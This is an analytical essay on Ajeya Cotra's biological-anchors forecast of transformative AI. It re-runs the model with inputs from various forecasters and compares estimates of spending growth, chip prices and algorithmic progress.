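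Hadshar treats the two outer columns as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median forecasts. This is probably too wide as a range for the date. The aggressive run takes the extreme value on all three questions. If each extreme had a 5% chance and the three were independent, they would coincide once in 8,000 cases. A boom in AI would probably affect spending, chips and algorithms together, so the true chance is higher, but still below 5%. The range leaves out all uncertainty about the training requirement.

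### Why spending growth mattered most

If spending doubles every 8.4 years, $35 million in 2024 grows to about $300 million in 2050. On Cotra's inputs, spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2047 and is about $500 billion in 2050, more than a thousand times as much. FLOP per dollar in 2050 differs by a factor of only about nine.

We can use the path from Hobbhahn's inputs to estimate how much each difference changes the date. The path reaches the medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 FLOP in 2045 on Cotra's trends and in 2081 on the tournament's. This 36-year delay is close to the 38 years in the full model.

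| Input | Putting the tournament's value into Cotra's path | Putting Cotra's value into the tournament's path |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, spending | 11 years later | 24 years earlier |
| Halving time, price | 9 years later | 17 years earlier |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | 6 years later | 13 years earlier |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 1 year earlier | 2 years later |
| Halving time, algorithms | None | None |

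Spending growth has the largest effect in both columns, which matches what Hadshar found in the full model. The effects in the left column add up to only 25 years because the delays compound.

The superforecasters' values for the starting price bring the date slightly forward, because the best guess of 46% by 2050 uses Cotra's original figure, which is lower than the tournament's. The tournament's forecast looks pessimistic only next to her 2022 figure.

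The tournament's forecast for algorithms was also more optimistic than Cotra's, but this did not change the crossing date because the medium-horizon anchor reaches its ceiling first. With a halving time of 1.6 years, it does so in 2036, 45 years before the path crosses. With the 2.7-year halving time that Hadshar tried as a check, it still does so by 2047. Without the ceiling, the tournament path would cross in about 2052 instead of 2081, a bigger change than restoring Cotra's value for any single input would make.

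### What the forecasters were answering

None of the three questions matches Cotra's inputs exactly. The price question was about a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra's 2022 figure allows for the discounts that large companies get, which lower the price by a factor of two or three. Her long-run price trend also includes savings specific to AI, such as less precise arithmetic and chips in which moving data accounts for less of the cost, which the forecasters had no reason to count. The long-run disagreement is mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will arrive. Some teams expected them to, while others pointed to physical limits, scarce materials or a possible war over Taiwan.

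A single growth rate also distorts the spending forecasts. The median forecast for the largest run in 2030 was $100 million, which implies that spending doubles about every four years from 2024. Between 2030 and 2050, the doubling time rises to more than 12 years. The model averages the two periods into one doubling time of 8.4 years, so its spending grows more slowly than forecast until 2030 and faster than forecast from then until 2050. It then extends that rate for another 50 years.

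More fundamentally, the spending forecasts rest on different assumptions. Cotra estimated what a company would pay if it had already completed a billion-dollar training run and could see a transformative model within reach. Most of the lower tournament forecasts were current costs multiplied by a modest factor. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs, or that a shortage of text would keep language models small. These teams were predicting what companies would actually spend, and they did not expect transformative AI soon.

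In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about 35% by the same year. As one reader of the results pointed out, people who accepted her training requirement would probably have forecast more spending too. The re-run therefore combines her estimate of how much computation is needed with spending forecasts from people who thought transformative AI by 2070 was very unlikely.

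The survey answers are not a reliable guide to what the forecasters believed, either. The same group gave a 3% chance that growth would pass that threshold by 2100, but the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070. They also gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that included AI cheap enough to replace human labour entirely.

### Forecasts that had failed by 2023

Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022. If so, the forecast that the largest run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022. The forecasters could not have known this, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Kokotajlo still faulted the forecasters, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing, so the money for much larger runs was clearly available.

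The price forecast was also wrong. By 2023 Epoch AI put the best available chips at about 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar, nearly three times the most aggressive tournament value for 2024. Cotra's 2022 figure for 2025 was already too low as well, though by much less. Her forecast of a billion-dollar run could still come true, but no known run in 2023 had cost nearly that much, and she had become less confident in the forecast after technology companies' share prices fell.

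According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%, to the progress that AI made on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. None of these tests is an input to Cotra's model, but the same people made these forecasts at the same time as their forecasts of its inputs, and their errors were in the same direction.

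Across all 38 questions that had an answer by then, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule would have produced very different spending inputs from those of the forecasters, who expected a sharp slowdown.

### Hadshar's own choice of inputs

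Hadshar also compared the two sets of inputs in a personal assessment, which she wrote in early 2023 and later updated. She had worked with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022 and said this might have biased her. She still expected Cotra's estimates to be closer to the truth on four of the five inputs, and expected the tournament's forecasts to be closer only on the pace of algorithmic progress.

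| Input | Hadshar's choice | How she chose it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 6e18 | Epoch AI's current estimate, extended along its recent trend |
| Halving time, price | 2.6 years | The most aggressive tournament value |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $650 million | Halfway between Cotra's best guess and her conservative figure |
| Doubling time, spending | 3 years | Cotra's value, slightly lengthened |
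| Halving time, algorithms | 1.3 to 2.3 years | Cotra's values, shortened by 35% |

She gave little weight to the tournament's long-run spending forecasts because its near-term ones had already proved so wrong. But she also thought Cotra's spending forecast was too high, since a company would need an extraordinary share of the economy to spend 1% of GDP on one training run, and governments might never get involved.

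These inputs give a 53% chance by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's 46%, because they include a newer price of computation. On the path used above, Hadshar's inputs cross in 2043, two years before Cotra's. With Cotra's original starting price, they would cross in 2048, three years after Cotra's, because Hadshar starts from a smaller training run and assumes that spending grows more slowly. The faster algorithmic progress she assumes again has no effect on this path.

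Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her own forecast. She had not formed a view on the training requirement, and she was reluctant to rely much on a model so sensitive to its inputs. An output close to 0% or 100% would have influenced her more than one in the middle.

### The same forecasts in a different model

Hadshar got a median of 2036 with the Direct Approach's default trends, which extend recent history. The median moved to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs.

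Spending growth was again the most important input. The model's default range is 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%. Current spending hardly mattered, since the superforecasters' figure of $35 million was more than half of the default $60 million. In Cotra's model, the same figure replaced $1 billion.

Algorithmic progress came a close second, although it had no visible effect in Cotra's model. The effects differed because the same forecast replaced different values. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years, or 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, is faster than the 0.15 Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor but less than half the 0.4 in Epoch AI's central estimate.

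### Kokotajlo's 2030

Kokotajlo has reached a median of about 2030 in two ways. One was to replace only the training requirement. The other, as he recalled, was to go through Cotra's spreadsheet and correct each input to match his own view. He has published neither set of inputs, so nobody else can repeat the calculations. When a reader asked for a write-up, he could offer only a short summary from 2021 and some posts on narrower points. Yudkowsky has questioned whether Kokotajlo arrived at the date before he chose the inputs. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model changed his intuitions, though he agreed that his intuitions also guided his choices.

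Hadshar accepted that the tournament's forecasts are "a rounding error" for someone with Kokotajlo's estimate of the training requirement, but said they move the median by 40 years for anyone who shares Cotra's estimate. Another reader thought the forecasts would also notably delay Kokotajlo's date, because spending would hardly increase. The path can be used to estimate that delay.

| Training requirement | Date on Cotra's trends | Date on the tournament's trends | Delay |
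|---|---|---|---|
| 3e34 FLOP (Cotra's medium-horizon anchor) | 2045 | 2081 | 36 years |
| 6e31 FLOP (the same anchor with Hobbhahn's multiplier) | 2036 | 2056 | 20 years |
| 2e29 FLOP (low enough to give 2030) | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |

A five-year delay is significant for a date in 2030, but it is a seventh of the delay at Cotra's requirement, because the path crosses the lower requirement before algorithms reach their ceiling. The requirement also matters more when trends are slow. Moving from the top row to the bottom row brings the date forward by 15 years on Cotra's trends and by 46 years on the tournament's.

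Informed people's forecasts moved the median up to 22 years earlier or almost 40 years later than Cotra's. The late dates have held up worst because they depend on spending and price forecasts that were already wrong in 2023. When Hadshar replaced those forecasts with values closer to the evidence, the median returned to the late 2040s. The remaining gap between her median and the dates of Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo comes almost entirely from differing forecasts of the training requirement, none of which could yet be tested.

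## Re-runs with observed trends

By 2025, five years of data could replace some of the guesses that Cotra and the tournament forecasters had made. Epoch AI had measured how fast spending was growing and how fast chips and algorithms were improving. Nobody could measure the training requirement, but AI systems had begun to do useful work, which gave forecasters a way to estimate it without comparisons to brains or evolution.

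### Measured growth in Davidson's model

In February 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's trends into Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's framework to include AI speeding up its own development.

| Growth per year | Davidson's original inputs | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 1.9-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
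| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 12-fold |

Crox also lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. He reported the effects of the changes separately and combined. The dates are for AI that could do every task people were paid to do in 2020.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

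Lowering the requirement makes the date eight years earlier if Crox makes that change first, and about six years earlier if he makes it second. Faster growth makes it about five years earlier as the first change and about three as the second. The requirement therefore has the larger effect in either order, although of the two, Epoch AI had measured only the growth rates.

Crox's headline date was about 2030, the mean of three scenarios. The central one gives 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035. The central scenario assumes that the measured trends will slow. Growth in physical computation falls from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, because keeping up the old pace would require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Algorithmic progress slows from threefold to 2.25-fold.

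### A requirement estimated from existing systems

Davidson's model links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. If a forecaster knows what share AI can do at one level of compute, they can use the model to calculate how much compute AI would need to do the rest.

Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 were trained with about 1e27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. He started from Llama 3.1 because Meta has published its parameter count and the amount of text used to train it. Its training took about 3e25 physical FLOP, or 5e26 effective FLOP after adjusting for two and a half years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. He had to guess the sizes of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their prices. He then assumed that such systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

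On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more. If every doubling below 20% takes the same factor, 2.5% is 0.6 orders of magnitude above 1%, and 5.4 remain:

1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32 FLOP

This is close to the 2e32 that Crox used. The 2.5% is the weakest number in the calculation. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value, so 2.5% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 a year would be worth about $1,000 a month. Crox's evidence came from METR tests in which the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering problems as people given roughly four hours. Such tests don't measure what share of a research job a model can take over, and Crox admitted that the figure was hard to support with evidence.

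A different guess wouldn't have changed the date much. Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% gives a requirement of 1e33 FLOP, and starting from 10% gives about 3e31. Effective compute growing 12-fold a year would cover that gap of 1.5 orders of magnitude in less than a year and a half, compared with almost four years at Davidson's original growth rate. The length of the curve is just as uncertain. In his conservative scenario, Crox stretched it from six orders of magnitude to eight and started from 1%, which raises the requirement to 1e35.

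The requirement also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved only 1.3-fold a year since 2022, Llama 3.1 would count as 6e25 effective FLOP instead of 5e26, and a requirement extrapolated from it would be eight times lower. A forecaster who underestimates past progress therefore also underestimates the requirement, which partly offsets the error, but Cotra's biological requirement has no such correction.

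### Was algorithmic progress the error that mattered?

A year later, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* used Crox's comparison to argue that Cotra's date was so late mainly because she had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold. He explains that she took her rate from an easy task. Researchers had already found most of the ways to match AlexNet's old score with less compute, but many efficiency gains remained at the frontier of AI.

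Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But the growth rates alone only bring the forecast to late 2034. The earlier dates also depend on cutting the training requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, which came from Crox's guess about automation.

Algorithms account for only part of the faster growth. Measured in orders of magnitude, the switch from 1.3-fold to threefold algorithmic progress makes up a little over half of the difference between Crox's two totals, 2.5-fold and 12-fold. With Alexander's totals of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, the share is about three quarters.

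Cotra's own model gives his diagnosis more support. The rough calculation below replaces inputs on the central path, which needs 3e34 FLOP. For observed physical computation, it starts from 5e26 FLOP in 2025, based on fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4, and keeps Cotra's limit on spending. Crox's requirement becomes about 2e33 FLOP when restated with 2020 algorithms.

| Inputs replaced | Algorithmic ceiling of 1,000 times | No algorithmic ceiling |
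|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2040 |
| Physical computation | 2038 | 2038 |
| Training requirement | 2037 | 2037 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2039 | 2031 |
| Physical computation and algorithmic progress | 2036 | 2030 |
| All three | 2031 | 2029 |

Without the ceiling, threefold progress brings the crossing forward about three times as far as the lower requirement does. In Davidson's model, the lower requirement has the larger effect, mainly because Davidson started from a much higher requirement. Crox's figure is 3.7 orders of magnitude below his but only 1.2 below Cotra's.

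Updating only the physical computation inputs to match observed trends makes little difference to the forecast, because two errors offset each other. The largest training runs of 2025 were several times smaller than the billion-dollar run Cotra expected, but their computation was growing fourfold a year instead of 1.9-fold.

In the re-runs with Hobbhahn's and Hadshar's inputs, the path that stood in for the full model's median is slower than the central path because it uses Cotra's original price of computation and doubles spending only every 2.5 years. With Cotra's ceiling on algorithms, it reaches 4e35 FLOP in 2052 at either pace of algorithmic progress, but with threefold progress and no ceiling it does so in 2034. Alexander's diagnosis therefore fits Cotra's model if the ceiling is removed, but Crox's re-run is poor evidence for that diagnosis.

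One published reply to Alexander rejects the diagnosis. Its author attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and considers them the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had predicted. The author estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less computation to train it. The reply also argues that estimating the training requirement was always the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it badly wrong.

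The crossing date can't settle this dispute because it depends on the requirement and the algorithmic gain only through their ratio, R ÷ A(t). A requirement a hundred times lower gives the same year as an algorithmic gain a hundred times larger. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the gain separately, and the result depends on what the analyst counts as algorithmic gain. An analyst could treat reasoning models as better algorithms, as a sign that the requirement was lower than Cotra thought, or as something her model didn't cover.

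Reasoning models have a modest effect on any of these readings. One estimate in a survey by Epoch AI found that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training computation would. If algorithms otherwise improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain is equivalent to 1.3 years on the central path. That agrees with Alexander's view that the change was too small to explain an error of about twenty years.

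### Ceilings that were meant to last until 2100

Cotra allowed for algorithms to improve by a total of 100 to 100,000 times between 2020 and the end of the century. At a threefold improvement each year, they would reach the low end of that range in about four years.

| Anchors | Ceiling | Reached at 2.1-fold a year | Reached at 3-fold | Reached at 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, short horizon | 100 times | 2026 | 2024 | 2023 |
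| Genome, medium horizon | 1,000 times | 2029 | 2026 | 2024 |
| Long horizon | 10,000 times | 2032 | 2028 | 2025 |
| Evolution | 100,000 times | 2036 | 2030 | 2026 |

At the measured rate, algorithmic progress had reached the forecast's eighty-year limit for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by early 2024, and for the genome and medium-horizon anchors by the spring of 2026. Even at 2.1-fold a year, one of the lower estimates, progress reaches the lowest limit in 2026.

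Cotra expected algorithmic progress towards a transformative model to be slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. But it would have to be about 9% a year, compared with the measured threefold a year, for total gains to stay under the 1,000-fold ceiling until 2100.

### Three estimates that agree, and a reason to doubt them

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which related the prediction error of hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 to their size, training data and release date. The computation needed to reach the same result halved about every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000-fold.

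*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with two other estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a rate of about fourfold a year, and researchers who studied the falling price of using open models found about threefold. The halving times are all between six and eight months, so the rate can look settled.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are not settled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and computation to use after they know how good their methods are. A developer with excellent methods may get good results with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs far more. An analyst who sees only the results will then conclude that data helps little and attribute the improvement to the passage of time, which stands in for better algorithms.

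In the simplified version of Whitfill's argument, the estimated rate of progress is a ratio:

rate of algorithmic progress = β_year ÷ β

Here β_year describes how fast error falls with time, and β describes how fast it falls as data grows. The 2024 study estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and so avoid the problem, give about 0.37. If the experiments are right and β_year is unchanged, the study overstates the rate by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this divides the logarithm of the yearly gain by about nine, so a threefold gain becomes the ninth root of three, or 1.13-fold.

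Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the companies with the most data also have the best methods, because the analyst would then credit data with gains that came from algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and at 16.5% when they were paired with more. Whitfill also co-wrote a separate statistical estimate, which Epoch AI lists as threefold a year, with a 95% range of twofold to 40-fold.

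Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of the problem. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. To find out what computation does without help from better algorithms, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

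where k is the benefit of more computation and b the quality of the algorithms. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the same capability needed exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times, less computation each year.

Small errors in k matter a great deal because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Ho and colleagues had only three model families to estimate it from, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of progress of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gave 0.12 and twentyfold. They couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Across the families, the plausible range ran from no progress to fiftyfold a year. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

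The best guess in Epoch AI's survey is tenfold progress a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including improvements made after the main stage of training. Its author, who helped write three of the studies in it, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Tenfold progress a year would also mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

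### Gains that depend on scale and data

Cotra's model multiplies physical computation by an algorithmic gain that depends only on the date. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the gain also depends on how much computation a developer uses. They retrained small language models with old and new methods. Most of the newer methods each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction was about the same at every size they tried.

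The main exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the savings in the largest training runs of 2023 by extrapolating this pattern.

| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 scale |
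|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total since 2012 | 3,360 times |

The total is 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes become more valuable with scale and together account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. In its summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, put the share at 91% for the training runs of 2025.

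The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the target of 1.3e22 FLOP requires extrapolating several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Scale also can't explain all AI progress. Epoch AI points out that AI improved over the year before its survey without much growth in training computation.

For Cotra's forecast, the choice of starting point is the more serious problem. Successive Transformers seem to improve by 63% a year over an LSTM just because developers make them larger, but they show no yearly gain over an earlier Transformer. Cotra defined her requirement with the algorithms of 2020, when developers already used Transformers, and she counts larger training runs under spending and price. A rate measured from an LSTM would therefore count part of that growth twice. Without the first row of the table, the gain by 2023 is only about tenfold.

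Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data was worth a factor of 12 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

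If the two multiply, the gain is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is still below Cotra's lowest ceiling. Including the tenfold gain from reasoning models makes it about 440-fold, or 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the original threefold estimate and well above the lowest ceiling. The starting point also suits Cotra's forecast because it is a recipe from 2019.

This sum could be too high or too low. The experiments were small, and gains may be bigger at larger scales. But Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlap: a set of changes whose individual savings multiply to a factor of 21.7 saved only a factor of 7.9 together. Reasoning models also need much more computation each time someone uses them, which Cotra's crossing condition leaves out.

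### What the newest figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, by then at METR, analysed the figures with two colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

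This isn't a direct measure of algorithmic progress, because more computation also lowers the loss. The factor of seven also doesn't apply directly to growth in effective compute. If each equal fall in loss takes the same multiple of effective compute, and effective compute was growing 12-fold a year before the change, a slope seven times steeper would mean growth of 12^7, or about 36 million-fold, a year, which is hard to believe.

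A delay at OpenAI could explain much of the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. Even spread over the whole period, the improvement would have a slope two to three times as steep as the earlier one. At the low end of that range, if effective compute on the central path, with threefold algorithms and no ceiling, had started growing twice as fast in orders of magnitude at the start of 2026, the crossing would move from 2031 to mid-2028.

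Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining loss was about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a common capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The two models are 0.74 units apart on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. With their value of k, closing that gap through pretraining alone would take about 80 times more computation.

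In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 1e26 FLOP, and outside estimates of their training computation had usually been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models, studies that rely on those estimates understate how much algorithms have improved.

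This supports Alexander's choice of input, though Kaplan's evidence comes from a single company. It also shows that actual training runs can fall far short of the forecast's budget. On Cotra's trends, a developer could afford about 7e27 FLOP in 2026, at least 70 times what Anthropic used for most of its models. Starting the central path from 1e26 FLOP that year, with threefold algorithmic progress and no ceiling, would delay the crossing by about two and a half years, to mid-2033. But the forecast is based on what a developer could afford, and a company that gets good results from a smaller run has little reason to spend the rest.

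### What the disagreement is worth in years

The table below gives the crossing date for the medium-horizon requirement under each competing rate, using Cotra's spending and price trends and no ceiling on algorithms. The first column of dates applies each rate from 2020. The second assumes threefold progress until 2025 and applies the new rate afterwards.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Same rate since 2020 | Threefold until 2025, then this rate |
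|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold | Threefold, with Whitfill's first-pass correction | 2048 | 2039 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2034 | 2033 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2031 | 2031 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2028 | 2029 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's survey, best guess | 2026 | 2029 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's survey, top of the 80% range | Before 2025 | 2027 |

Across the central estimates, from 2.1-fold to tenfold, the dates span about eight years in the first column and four in the second. Half of the spread therefore comes from disagreement about how much algorithms have already improved since 2020. Whitfill's correction has a much larger effect than any of the faster estimates, because slow algorithmic progress makes the forecast depend more on spending and cheaper chips, and spending has reached its limit by the 2040s.

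Faster algorithmic progress also makes the forecast less sensitive to the training requirement. Each order of magnitude in the requirement shifts the forecast by 2.4 years on Cotra's trends, 1.3 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and just under one year if they improve sixfold. Two forecasters whose requirements differ by four orders of magnitude would be almost ten years apart on Cotra's trends, but about four years apart with sixfold improvement.

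## What the forecast still says when every input is uncertain

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 13% a year to fiftyfold. A forecaster who considers the question unsettled would want to enter a range, but Cotra's forecast treats only the training requirement as uncertain.

Matthew Barnett, who later helped develop the Direct Approach, made this his main criticism in February 2022, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Hobbhahn made the same criticism later that year in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He wanted each rate to be a distribution that could change over time. The spreadsheet had no place for one, so he widened his personal forecast by hand. The Direct Approach model solves the problem by accepting ranges.

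### A range for one input

To see how uncertainty about one input affects the forecast, take the central path, where spending and price follow Cotra's trends and the training requirement is 3e34 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate is that algorithmic progress halves this requirement every two years, with a 90% chance that the true halving time is between one and four years (a lognormal distribution).

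| Chance that algorithms improve faster than this | Halving time | Crossing with no algorithmic ceiling | Crossing with a ceiling of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 year | 2034 | 2039 |
| 25% | 1.5 years | 2038 | 2039 |
| 50% | 2 years | 2040 | 2040 |
| 75% | 2.7 years | 2041 | 2041 |
| 95% | 4 years | 2045 | 2045 |

Without the ceiling, the dates spread about five years to either side of 2040. With it, fast progress moves the date only ten weeks earlier, while slow progress still moves it five years later, so nearly all the uncertainty about the pace is on the later side.

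In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander suggests that if the forecast had used distributions for the rates, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. On this path, the analysis would have shown this only if the ceiling had a range too.

A range for one trend also adds little to the forecast's overall width. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Cotra's forecast already has 20 years between its 10% mark and its median. In the example without a ceiling, uncertainty about algorithms alone puts four years between the same two points. Together they give

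√(20² + 4²) ≈ 20.4 years

Three trends with that much uncertainty would widen the gap to 21.2 years if they were independent, and to 23.3 years if they always moved together. They probably move together to some extent, since an AI boom brings money for chips, training runs and researchers at the same time.

### Wider, or later as well?

Barnett concluded that the corrected forecast would be both later and wider, mainly because he expected slower hardware progress. The price of computation had been halving about every 3.5 years, and he expected that pace to hold or slow as chips approached physical limits. One cause of the slowdown was the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors also used less power and could run faster. Cotra had relied partly on an adviser's remark that Nvidia's A100 chip was much better than its predecessor, which Barnett considered particularly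 weak evidence for a faster trend. He thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

A commenter who works in a related industry added a reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's yearly output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces more, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The first commenter answered that higher output per factory stops helping once the world can't afford one factory, because nobody can build a fraction of one.

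Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that extra uncertainty makes early dates more likely too, so the criticism should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. He also doubted the hardware argument, because the relevant price is that of computation for large AI training runs, which specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic could bring down faster than the general trend. The evidence since then supports him on hardware. Hobbhahn had made the same argument as Barnett and withdrew it in 2023 for this reason.

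On the effect of uncertainty, both were partly right. Suppose a forecaster thinks Cotra's whole probability curve is equally likely to be ten years too late or ten years too early. The new probability for any year is the average of the old curve's values ten years later and ten years earlier:

| | Cotra's best guess | With ten years' doubt either way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 13% |
| Median date | 2052 | About 2056 |
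| Chance by 2085 | 75% | 72% |

(The values between published points come from straight lines, which probably exaggerates the change in the median.)

The early probability rises, as Kokotajlo expected. The median still moves later because Cotra's curve climbs faster before 2052 than after, so a ten-year delay lowers the probability for 2052 more than a ten-year advance raises it.

That result depends on the shape of the curve. Yudkowsky had already argued against the general idea that doubt should make a forecast later. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali argues that people who expect AGI soon are concentrating their probability in a narrow range of years, and that if they are unsure, they should adopt a wider distribution with a later median. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It is even wider, but it implies the very confident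 claim that there is about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years.

### How much the model should change anyone's mind

Before 2020, Barnett thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he wrote that Cotra's work had not moved him far from that view. He didn't say how he spread his probability over those years. The simplest assumption is that he spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that arrival in 10 to 20 years is as likely as arrival in 50 to 100.

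| Chance by | 10 to 100 years from 2020, even on a log scale | Cotra's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 8% | 10% |
| 2036 | 20% | 18% |
| 2052 | 51% | 50% |
| 2085 | 81% | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% | 78% |

The two columns are very close, so someone who started from Barnett's range would learn almost nothing about the date from the best-guess output, even before allowing for uncertainty in the trends. They would learn a great deal if they had instead thought AI was centuries away, as the economist Robin Hanson did. Barnett agreed that Cotra's work was a useful rebuttal of such views.

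Another commenter on Barnett's post framed the disagreement using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. He thought people were multiplying the odds of transformative AI before 2100 by six, when the evidence justified a factor of about two. If the prior chance was 25%, or odds of one to three, a factor of six gives 67% and a factor of two gives 40%. He was cautious because forecasters in 1950 had extrapolated energy consumption in a similar way and been badly wrong.

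In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), one researcher called Cotra's approach the worst way of predicting AI timelines except for all the others. The researcher argued that someone who starts with almost no information can reasonably change their mind a lot after hearing the first argument with some connection to reality. Another participant objected that people will produce weak arguments for any date, whatever the truth is, so hearing one is hardly evidence. They added that working out an unlikely hypothesis in detail doesn't make it more likely.

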